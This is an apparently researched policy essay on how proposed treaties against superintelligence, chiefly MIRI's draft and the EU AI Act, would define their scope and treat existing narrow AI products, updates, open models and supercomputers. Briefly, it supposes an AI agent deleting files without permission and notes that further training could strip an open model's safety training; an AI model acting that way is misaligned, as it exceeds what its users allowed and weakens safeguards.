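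The 10²⁶ threshold excludes every narrow model in the table, but it also excludes eight of the ten general ones. Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, which both make general-purpose models, had not reached it by July 2026, according to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used. The threshold is reasonable in a law that mainly requires large companies to publish information. As the limit in a treaty to prevent superintelligence, it would let developers use a hundred times as much training compute as MIRI would allow.

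In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing regulation on the developer itself, using a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. A company could not avoid the trigger by distilling a model or moving its spending from training to run time, because all of that spending would count. The trigger would also not cover universities and small firms, whatever they were building.

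Spending does not distinguish general from narrow AI any better than compute does. A drug company might spend a billion dollars a year on protein models, and lawmakers would have to add the word "frontier" to the spending test, and define it, to exclude that company. Efficient developers could also fall below the spending threshold. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 an hour. Its total research budget was certainly much larger, but a foreign inspector would have to find that out from the company's accounts.

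This last difficulty is serious for a treaty, because American and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust accounts approved in the other country. Either government could also divide a large project among several small companies. A military laboratory has no revenue, so SB 53's revenue test would never classify it as a large developer, however much compute it used.

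## Who decides borderline cases and moves the line?

Somebody has to decide whether Evo 2 counts as narrow, and whether a transcription service that now drafts emails has become general-purpose. Somebody also has to change the rule when it stops working. These powers can matter more than the definition, because an official who grants exemptions freely can weaken a strict limit, and a government that blocks every update can leave a sound limit out of date.

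### MIRI's technical body

Scher and colleagues give most of these decisions to their Coalition Technical Body, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The Executive Council, on which both countries sit, appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her.

| Decision | Who makes it | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site | The run can't start |
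| Exempting an activity | Technical body | No exemption |
| Adding a method to the AI Technique Whitelist | Technical body | Large runs can't use the method |
| Classing restricted research as "controlled" (monitored) or "banned" | Research Controls division of the technical body | The old classification stands |
| Lowering a threshold in an emergency | Director-General | The change lapses after thirty days |
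| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Executive Council | No inspection |

Deadlock affects projects and rules in opposite ways. If the two countries disagree about one training run, the run doesn't happen, so the veto makes the treaty stricter. If they disagree about lowering a threshold, the old number stays, and it becomes more lenient as algorithms improve. Drafters could reverse that default by making the threshold fall every year unless the Council voted to keep it. With a threefold annual fall, the limit after t years would be:

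10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10²³. The burden would fall partly on narrow AI, since a company that had legally trained a large weather model might be unable to train its replacement.

The whitelist also works against newcomers. Suppose a forecasting team invents a new network design. Article VIII would probably let the team test it on small models, as application-specific research. But the team would have to wait for the technical body to add the design to the list before training a full-size model with 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

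The emergency power is easier to defend. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. After thirty days the change needs the Council's approval. On MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, a data center with 10,000 H100s does about 10¹⁹ operations per second, so it could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. Two governments might need a month just to arrange a meeting, and in that time the data center could train about 25 such models. But a month is short for a negotiation between the United States and China, and Article III doesn't specify whether the Director-General could renew a change that had expired.

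In a dispute between governments, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Unresolved complaints go to the Council, which acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could certainly block a short-notice inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no member requested one in that treaty's first quarter-century. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

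### A committee to define dangerous research

The Research Controls division has the most discretion. Every party sends a representative to it. The division interprets the categories of restricted research, answers researchers' questions about them, and can change the definitions, subject to the veto. Once it classes a line of work as banned, parties may not fund, teach or publish it.

One reader of the paper reduced this to a simple description: a committee decides what counts as research toward artificial general intelligence, and the treaty bans it. The worry is that companies and governments would press the committee to loosen the boundary, and that if it gave in, everyone could go on pretending that the boundary was sound. The same reader suggested some replacements, offered as bad ideas that might prompt better ones:

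- Researchers declare a specific task in advance, such as driving a car. A task as broad as predicting text is not allowed.
- A system is illegal if other researchers can copy it into another field and it works well there.
- Developers must show, by disabling parts of the system, that it depends on knowledge of its own field.
- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to the field.
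- A system is illegal if testers can use it to do certain listed things.
- Nobody may run searches over very rich spaces of possible algorithms.

The transformer is a useful test case for these ideas. Its inventors could have declared machine translation as its task and given reasons mostly about translation. The copying test would have caught it, but only after somebody had copied it. That test would also catch the image-recognition networks that hospitals use on X-rays, because the same designs work on satellite photos. Disabling parts of a system is more promising, since an inspector could repeat the experiment, but someone would still have to decide how much the system's performance must drop. All six ideas would narrow the committee's discretion without removing it.

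MIRI replies that new methods would outpace any fixed wording. Scher and colleagues say governments might have to restrict brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms if these began to look like routes to superintelligence, and might also have to restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. A list written today could easily miss later methods, and renegotiating a treaty to add them takes years.

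MIRI's own proposal supports this reply, because its wording has already changed a good deal. Article VIII of the version published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricted all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". That would include research on a program that schedules trains using logical rules written by hand. The later draft restricts such work only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Since MIRI moved the line this far between its own drafts, a negotiated text would probably need revising too.

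Governments have given officials this kind of power before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and let a commission decide what to release. That system has lasted for eighty years. But officials with discretion may control too much as well as too little. The US government classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, by which time ordinary businesses needed it.

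A committee therefore seems unavoidable, but drafters could limit the damage it might do to narrow AI. They could require it to publish its reasons and answer by a deadline, and they could protect researchers who relied on a previous ruling. MIRI's team has acknowledged that it doesn't yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

### The right to answer back

The EU's AI Act gives developers more of these protections. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP condition for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will meet it. The developer can submit evidence with the notification that this model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

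The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the market, which the Commission presumes is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the Commission in court.

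The Commission can change the threshold itself by a "delegated act", a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. Changing the threshold this way is much easier than amending the Act but far slower than MIRI's emergency procedure.

A carmaker seeking an exemption under MIRI's draft has none of these rights, although it has more to lose because a refusal stops the project. The treaty could at least entitle applicants to a decision by a deadline, with reasons.

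A right of appeal would be harder to arrange, because rival powers would have to accept the judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals body worked for more than two decades, but it lost its ability to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of AI safety institutes, which would audit a developer's information security and management as well as its models. The institutes have technical staff that a court would lack, but they are government bodies, so a Chinese developer might not expect a fair hearing from the American institute.

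### Lessons from three arms treaties

In its paper, MIRI uses arms control mainly to show that such rules are feasible, and warns that precedents don't prove the rules will work. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, also acknowledges that several earlier agreements had flaws, some of which were problems of scope.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a definition based on purpose with lists of chemicals. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, with a Novichok nerve agent. The attack was already illegal under the definition, which covers any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill. But no Novichok agent was on the lists, so companies and governments had no duty to declare these agents to inspectors. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed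 adding two groups of them, and Russia made a separate proposal. The members adopted both proposals in November 2019, the first change ever to the lists, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

The purpose test also had a borderline case, because the convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater where militants were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exemption allowed this. The members did not decide until 2021, when they voted that spraying such chemicals was inconsistent with law enforcement. An AI treaty that exempted "medical technology" could lead to equally long arguments about the word "medical".

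Numbers are supposed to prevent such arguments, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows that they can start new ones. The two sides agreed on 150 kilotons and then disagreed about how to measure it. American experts estimated Soviet tests from their shock waves, using a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which raised the magnitude by roughly 0.35 for the same explosion. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 440 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. In 1988 each country let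 the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. A protocol on measurement followed, and the treaty finally entered into force in December 1990.

Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute can be off by a similar factor, so two governments could easily repeat the nuclear dispute unless inspectors can see the developer's records, as MIRI proposes.

The 1974 test ban treaty also exempted civilian nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for projects such as digging reservoirs, and left them to a separate agreement. Weapons designers could learn much the same things from a civilian explosion as from a military one, so in 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual civilian explosions. This precedent is awkward for supporters of exemptions for narrow AI, because it suggests that negotiators may do better to apply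 one limit to harmless and dangerous activities when inspectors can't tell them apart.

Developers can also design systems to fall just below a numerical threshold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons built exclusively to carry aircraft. In 1929 Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons, so that it would not count toward the country's carrier allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this loophole by counting carriers of any size. An AI company could similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below MIRI's reporting threshold, and focus on improving its data.

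The Washington treaty had no inspectors, so navies depended on declarations, spies and chance discoveries. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard staff discovered that it was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. A trained model is harder to check than a ship, which has to enter a harbor sometimes. The model can stay in one building, and nobody can tell from its size how much compute went into it.

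### Changing the limit after governments have signed

A treaty also needs a procedure for expected changes. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, if members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could use the fast procedure to adjust a compute threshold and the slow one to cover a new kind of system. But the United States and China would then have to give up their vetoes over the threshold, which seems unlikely.

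American courts could be another obstacle. After the US ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's members made decisions about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. A thirty-day change by MIRI's Director-General could run into the same problem, unless Congress had already told a federal agency to put such changes into effect.

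Unlike tightening a limit, raising one requires governments to agree first that the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined past arms and environmental treaties and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The treaties mostly covered what happens when one state wants to leave early.

Finke considers handing the decision to a council of experts, which might estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the limit. But governments could disagree with the council's judgment, or care more than it did about unemployment. They might refuse to sign if the council could overrule them. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific technical problems, such as proving mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements. That would be easier to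 check but might miss the real danger. Companies would also work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty set, regardless of its purpose, while other groups might try to keep the limit in place after it had become unnecessary.

A fixed expiry date avoids these arguments, though companies could spend the final year preparing for a race. Finke recommends combining a date with a new organization. Governments would set up the organization when the treaty began, and at the end of a fixed period it would specify the conditions for safely raising the limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest a frontier data center has been built so far, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one. The plan gives experts time to learn before they write the conditions, but it postpones the hardest decision,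 and a government might hesitate to sign without knowing the conditions.

### Borderline cases between rivals

All these procedures assume that both great powers want the treaty to work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that they should, because mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. The second part of their proposal applies the constraints to the process of developing and deploying frontier AI, and relies on verification, reporting and independent audits. This focus would suit a treaty that must apply before a model is finished. But auditors can't check compliance without knowing which developers the rules cover, so a process-based treaty also needs a scope clause and someone to interpret it.

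NIPP (2026), a US national security think tank, expects China to cheat. It argues that the rule of law would make American companies largely obey the rules, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that companies in China did not. It compares this with Germany's treatment of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. If that is right, vague wording is especially dangerous, because a careful American company would stay well clear of the line while a Chinese one used every ambiguity. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which violated a treaty with no inspectors, supports the warning. The seismic dispute is evidence against it, since some of the supposed Soviet cheating was probably a measurement error.

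Disputes would arise even if nobody cheated. Suppose twenty borderline models come up each year, and the two governments' experts have a 5% chance of disagreeing about each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disagreement in a year is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The two governments that negotiated the 1974 test ban agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict the yield of a nuclear test exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. An AI treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could apply the same rule to a model such as ESM3, which by one estimate exceeded that figure by 7%.

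## What each definition would do to existing products

Companies already sell thousands of AI products, while most treaty proposals concentrate on systems that nobody has built yet. Seven examples show how each kind of definition would treat products already in use:

- a phone's photo recognition and its spellchecker, which each took less than 10²⁰ FLOP to train
- a tool for reading X-rays that its maker trained from scratch
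- a similar tool built on MedGemma, which Google released in 2025 as a medical version of its general-purpose model Gemma 3
- a driving system that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train
- a consumer chatbot whose model took 10²⁶ FLOP
- a coding agent that uses the same model with tools
- gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The driving and chatbot figures are assumptions, because companies rarely disclose them. For the X-ray tool trained from scratch, suppose its network needs 6 billion operations to read one image and about three times as many to learn from it. A hundred passes over a million images then take:

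3 × 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 100 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

MedGemma's larger version has 27 billion parameters. It is built on a Gemma 3 model that Google trained on 14 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb.

The table uses one text for each definition and treats it as if it applied worldwide. The texts are MIRI's draft for compute, ControlAI's draft of the British bill for capability, the EU's AI Act for generality, Aguirre's tiers for autonomy, and the Council of Europe's convention for all AI.

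| Product | Compute | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photo recognition, spellcheck | Free; far below 10²² | Outside; no dangerous skill | Outside; few tasks | RT-0 or RT-1; narrow and passive | Probably nothing; rights not at stake |
| X-ray tool, trained from scratch | Free; far below 10²² | Outside | Outside; one task | RT-1 if as good as a specialist | State must manage risks to patients |
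| X-ray tool built on MedGemma | Tool can stay; a new base this large is banned | Tool outside; base restricted if its hacking or other listed skills improve | Tool outside if it does one task; base covered | RT-2 if the base's generality counts | Same as above; design is irrelevant |
| Driving system | Can stay; same-sized replacement needs a carve-out | Probably outside; drives vehicles but doesn't design them | Outside; one task | RT-2 if it drives expertly | State must manage risks to life |
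| Consumer chatbot | Can stay; later training capped | Updates must not aim to improve listed skills | Covered, in the stricter tier | RT-2, or RT-3 if easily made into an agent | Depends on use |
| Coding agent | Same as the chatbot | Most exposed; finding bugs helps hackers | Its model is covered | RT-3; strong in all three properties | Depends on use |
| gpt-oss-120B | Can stay; later training capped | Same limits for anyone who trains it further | Covered; some paperwork waived | RT-3 if expert-level, but can't have a permanent off switch | Depends on each user |

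The phone features and the X-ray tool trained from scratch face no substantial limits or duties under any definition. The chatbot and the coding agent face them under every definition except the last. The treatment of the other three products varies most between definitions.

The driving system fares worst under the compute limit. The carmaker could keep its cars on the road, but each update could use at most 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the original training. A replacement of the same size would need a carve-out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council to grant one. Under the later draft, the technical body decides, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

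How a company builds a product can matter more to its classification than what the product does. The proofreading tool Apple launched for iPhones in 2024 used a language model with about 3 billion parameters that could also summarize and rewrite text. That model could well be general-purpose under the EU's definition, even though customers might call the tool a spellchecker.

### Running a model and training it

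Training changes a model's parameters. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses those parameters to produce an answer without changing them. A chatbot doesn't normally learn from a conversation unless its developer later trains it on the transcript.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training. If the chatbot uses 500 billion parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes:

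2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁵ FLOP

One H100 could do that in about a second at full speed. But a service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would use 10²⁴ FLOP daily, as much as the largest training run MIRI's draft allows. The draft doesn't limit this total, because its thresholds apply only to processes that change parameters. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing versions of ChatGPT.

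Inspectors can tell whether chips are training a model or answering users partly by how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, groups of chips process different data and must constantly exchange the resulting changes to the model, while groups that are only answering users have little to exchange. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, perhaps 64 to a group, so that they can run models but can't efficiently train a large one together. He acknowledges that better methods of distributed training could defeat this.

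The permission to run existing models is also conditional. Under Article VII, owners must switch off AI hardware if the technical body decides that it can't adequately verify what the hardware is doing. A legal chatbot could therefore go offline because the inspectors' equipment wasn't good enough.

### Updates and safety fixes

MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to every later training run of the chatbot. It equals 0.1% of the original training:

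10²³ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.001

Whether this is enough depends on the update. At 500 billion parameters, each token of training takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, which gives these results for some illustrative changes:

| Change to the chatbot | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New written instructions, or a web search tool | None | None | Free |
| Training it to refuse a new kind of harmful request | 100 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | Free |
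| Teaching it a specialized subject | 10 billion | 3 × 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Refreshing it with a large amount of new text | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Small safety fixes would therefore be easy. A developer could also train a separate filter to block dangerous answers, without needing permission if the training took less than 10²² FLOP. The chatbot could search the web for recent events. Better prompting could also make it more useful without any training, and such gains are sometimes large even for an old model. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for these gains.

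Larger safety fixes are harder. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to stop an agent from deleting files without permission, and the model has to write and learn from 5 billion tokens of practice attempts:

(2 + 6) × 5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

The developer would need both inspectors' written approval and could use only whitelisted techniques. In the version published with the book, a developer who received no reply within 30 days could go ahead, although the agency could extend the period any number of times. The later draft has no such rule. Article IV(4) mentions safety evaluations as a possible exception but doesn't mention safety fixes, though the Director-General could add those.

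If a problem, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, comes from a model's original training data, the most thorough remedy may be to train a new model without that material. The draft would ban this for the chatbot because training the replacement would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could only patch the old model, filter its answers or withdraw it.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by creating a fast procedure for safety fixes, but inspectors would have to decide which fixes were genuine. Training that makes an agent more reliable can also make it more capable, which is a reason to keep some limit but hardly justifies having no deadline for urgent repairs.

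*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, and only MIRI's sets a hard limit on post-training. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to original training and post-training combined, so the chatbot's developer could spend nine times the original training compute on post-training before reaching it.

### The EU's one-third rule

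The EU is much more lenient about updates. The European Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the first large training run, and the developer's duties continue. On this reading, MedGemma is a later version of Gemma 3, even though Google trained it for medicine.

A different rule applies when another company changes the model. The European Commission confirms that the company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For the chatbot, that is:

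10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 330 times MIRI's limit and more than the estimated total for the original GPT-4. Exceeding MIRI's limit breaks the treaty, whereas a company that exceeds the EU's figure usually has to document its changes and the data it used, and follow copyright rules. If the original model is in the stricter tier, the company must also notify the Commission and manage the systemic risks.

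If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model in the stricter tier and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It expects few companies to reach the threshold at present.

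The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took well under one-third of V3's compute but greatly improved its mathematics and programming. If another company had done that work, it would not have become responsible for the new model under the one-third threshold. The Commission's underlying test is whether a change significantly affects generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification counted. But a treaty that relied on the threshold alone would let outsiders make large improvements to existing models without becoming responsible for them.

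Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if, for example, that is impossible for work already done or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify such cases.

According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules on high-risk AI will apply to systems already in service only if their design later changes significantly. The rules for AI safety components in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. They apply directly to medical devices, while the EU will regulate cars mainly through its existing vehicle laws. A private clinic's X-ray tool could therefore stay outside the new rules for years if its maker made no significant design changes. It is less clear how the rules apply to public authorities, which may matter to public hospitals.

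This protects existing products from sudden new costs, but it also gives their makers a reason not to improve them. Replacing the tool's base model, for instance, would probably be a significant change.

### Narrow products built on general models

The X-ray tool built on MedGemma is the hardest case, because it is a narrow product that depends on a general model. Suppose a treaty like MIRI's exempts medical technology, and the tool's maker wants to adapt MedGemma to a hospital's images and reports. With 10 billion tokens of training data, this takes:

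6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The maker wouldn't need the exemption, because the total is below 10²² FLOP. The total is also far below the EU's one-third threshold, which is about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP for this model.

Google couldn't replace Gemma 3 with a model trained using the same compute. Training it would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice MIRI's limit, and Google couldn't call it medical technology because people would use it for other things too. The X-ray tool would remain legal, but its maker would have to keep building on a model from 2025.

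At first the hospital's tool would work as well as before, and its maker could still retrain it for a new scanner or a new disease. But the tool could no longer benefit from a base model that was better at interpreting images or less likely to invent a finding. If the base model had a serious weakness that fine-tuning couldn't remove, every tool built on it would keep that weakness.

One alternative would be the version of MedGemma with 4 billion parameters. Google trained its Gemma 3 base on about 4 trillion tokens, using roughly 10²³ FLOP. Google could replace this base if the inspectors approved, and could train the new model on answers from older, larger ones if the whitelist included that technique. A model of this size might be good enough for many tools.

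Google could also ask for an exemption to train a larger base model for medical use only. But a model learns much of its language and reasoning from general text. Including that text might produce the kind of general model the treaty was meant to prevent, but leaving it out might make the new model worse than the old one.

Some self-driving systems also depend on more general models. NVIDIA built its 2025 driving model, Alpamayo-R1, on a model that understands images and language. An exemption for self-driving vehicles would clearly cover training on road data, but it might not cover training a new version of the underlying model.

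Products that use a hosted model are even more exposed. MIRI's draft permits a developer to keep running an old model but doesn't require it to. If the developer withdrew the model, its customers would have to find another existing one or wait for a smaller replacement. Miotti's 2023 treaty would give them no time to do either, because it bans the use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger MedGemma and every tool that used it would become illegal at once.

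A ban based on capability could also stop developers from replacing a base model with one that was better at hacking. Aguirre's scheme would allow a new base model of this size under supervision. Drafters who want to protect narrow products must therefore also decide how to treat base models. They could, for example, allow replacements that are no more capable than the old ones at hacking or other dangerous tasks, but inspectors would then need the capability tests that MIRI's compute limit is designed to avoid.

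### Models people have already downloaded

Governments can ask a company to change a chatbot on its own servers, but they can't change the copies of gpt-oss-120B on other people's computers. The model can run on a single H100, so its users don't need a cluster large enough that they would have to declare it.

MIRI's post-training limit is looser for this model than for the chatbot. Although gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion parameters, it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. Under the 10²³ cap, each model could receive roughly this much further training in one run:

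chatbot: 10²³ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 33 billion tokens

gpt-oss-120B: 10²³ ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 trillion tokens

Someone could legally train gpt-oss-120B further on about 330 billion tokens without permission, if the work didn't involve restricted research. That is enough to change the model's behavior considerably, and could remove its safety training. A cap measured in operations therefore restricts companies with large models more than people who adapt smaller ones, though the large models are also more capable.

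The EU's rules on open models rely on the original developer. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open license, without charging for it, can skip some documentation and doesn't need a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions don't apply to models in the stricter tier. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, but the order wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

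Aguirre's scheme would make it very difficult to release an expert-level general model that users could run on their own computers and easily turn into an agent, because the developer couldn't guarantee a permanent off switch. A treaty could prevent such releases in future, but it would have little effect on models already released.

### Supercomputers and chip research

Exempting a product doesn't exempt the hardware it runs on. MIRI's draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and gives "every supercomputer" as an example. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that runs climate models and other scientific simulations, has about 24,000 chips roughly comparable to H100s. Under MIRI's efficiency assumptions, it could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours, which is a good reason to monitor it.

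The draft gives governments 120 days to place such clusters in declared facilities, though an appendix describes a slower schedule in which the smallest would be registered over two years. Large data centers could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval to transfer chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

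These duties might be tolerable for a national laboratory, but some technical restrictions could interfere with its research. Climate simulations divide the atmosphere among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Slowing the connections between chips would barely affect a chatbot but could make these simulations useless. The draft also lets the technical body restrict the precision of calculations to separate AI from other work. A supercomputer limited to 64-bit arithmetic could still run traditional climate models but would run AI weather models much more slowly. Inspectors could avoid the worst of these problems by adjusting their methods to each site, but scientists would depend on the inspectors' judgment.

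Other proposals would affect fewer hardware owners. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two that begin regulating hardware at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, equal to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Either threshold would exempt most university clusters. MIRI has also raised its own limit, from eight H100s in Scher's August 2025 talk to 16 now.

The chip restrictions would affect even people who never use a large cluster. Article VIII covers improvements in how AI-relevant chips are manufactured as well as how they are designed. Scher and colleagues note that factories make AI chips and smartphone chips with some of the same processes, so restricting improvements to them could also slow progress in phones, cars and medical scanners. They expect production monitoring to have relatively small side effects because inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart. That helps with monitoring sales,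 but not with research on a shared manufacturing process.

Article VI also lets the Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". A hospital would then compete with chatbot companies for a restricted supply, unless governments set some aside. The losses from slower chip development would also accumulate. If AI chips would otherwise have become 30% more efficient each year, a ten-year freeze would leave them using nearly 14 times as much electricity for the same work:

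1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8

This could matter more to an exempt carmaker than the limits on training, because a car has to carry its own computer and power supply.

### The economic cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean giving up some useful AI, but they don't estimate how much. In his talk, Scher made only a rough comparison with the Montreal Protocol. The market for ozone-damaging CFCs was worth about $10 billion when governments restricted them, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The second figure is 400 times the first, but it is the value of a company rather than the size of a market, so the ratio is little help in estimating what a treaty would cost.

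It says even less about exempt products. A useful estimate would have to separate the cost of inspections and moving hardware from the value of improvements that companies could no longer make. MIRI suggests that governments could buy some chips or subsidize electricity for owners who move them, which would cover part of the first cost. The loss from forgone improvements is probably larger, and would fall partly on hospitals, carmakers and laboratories that never built a frontier model. That loss would also depend heavily on how long the limits lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.
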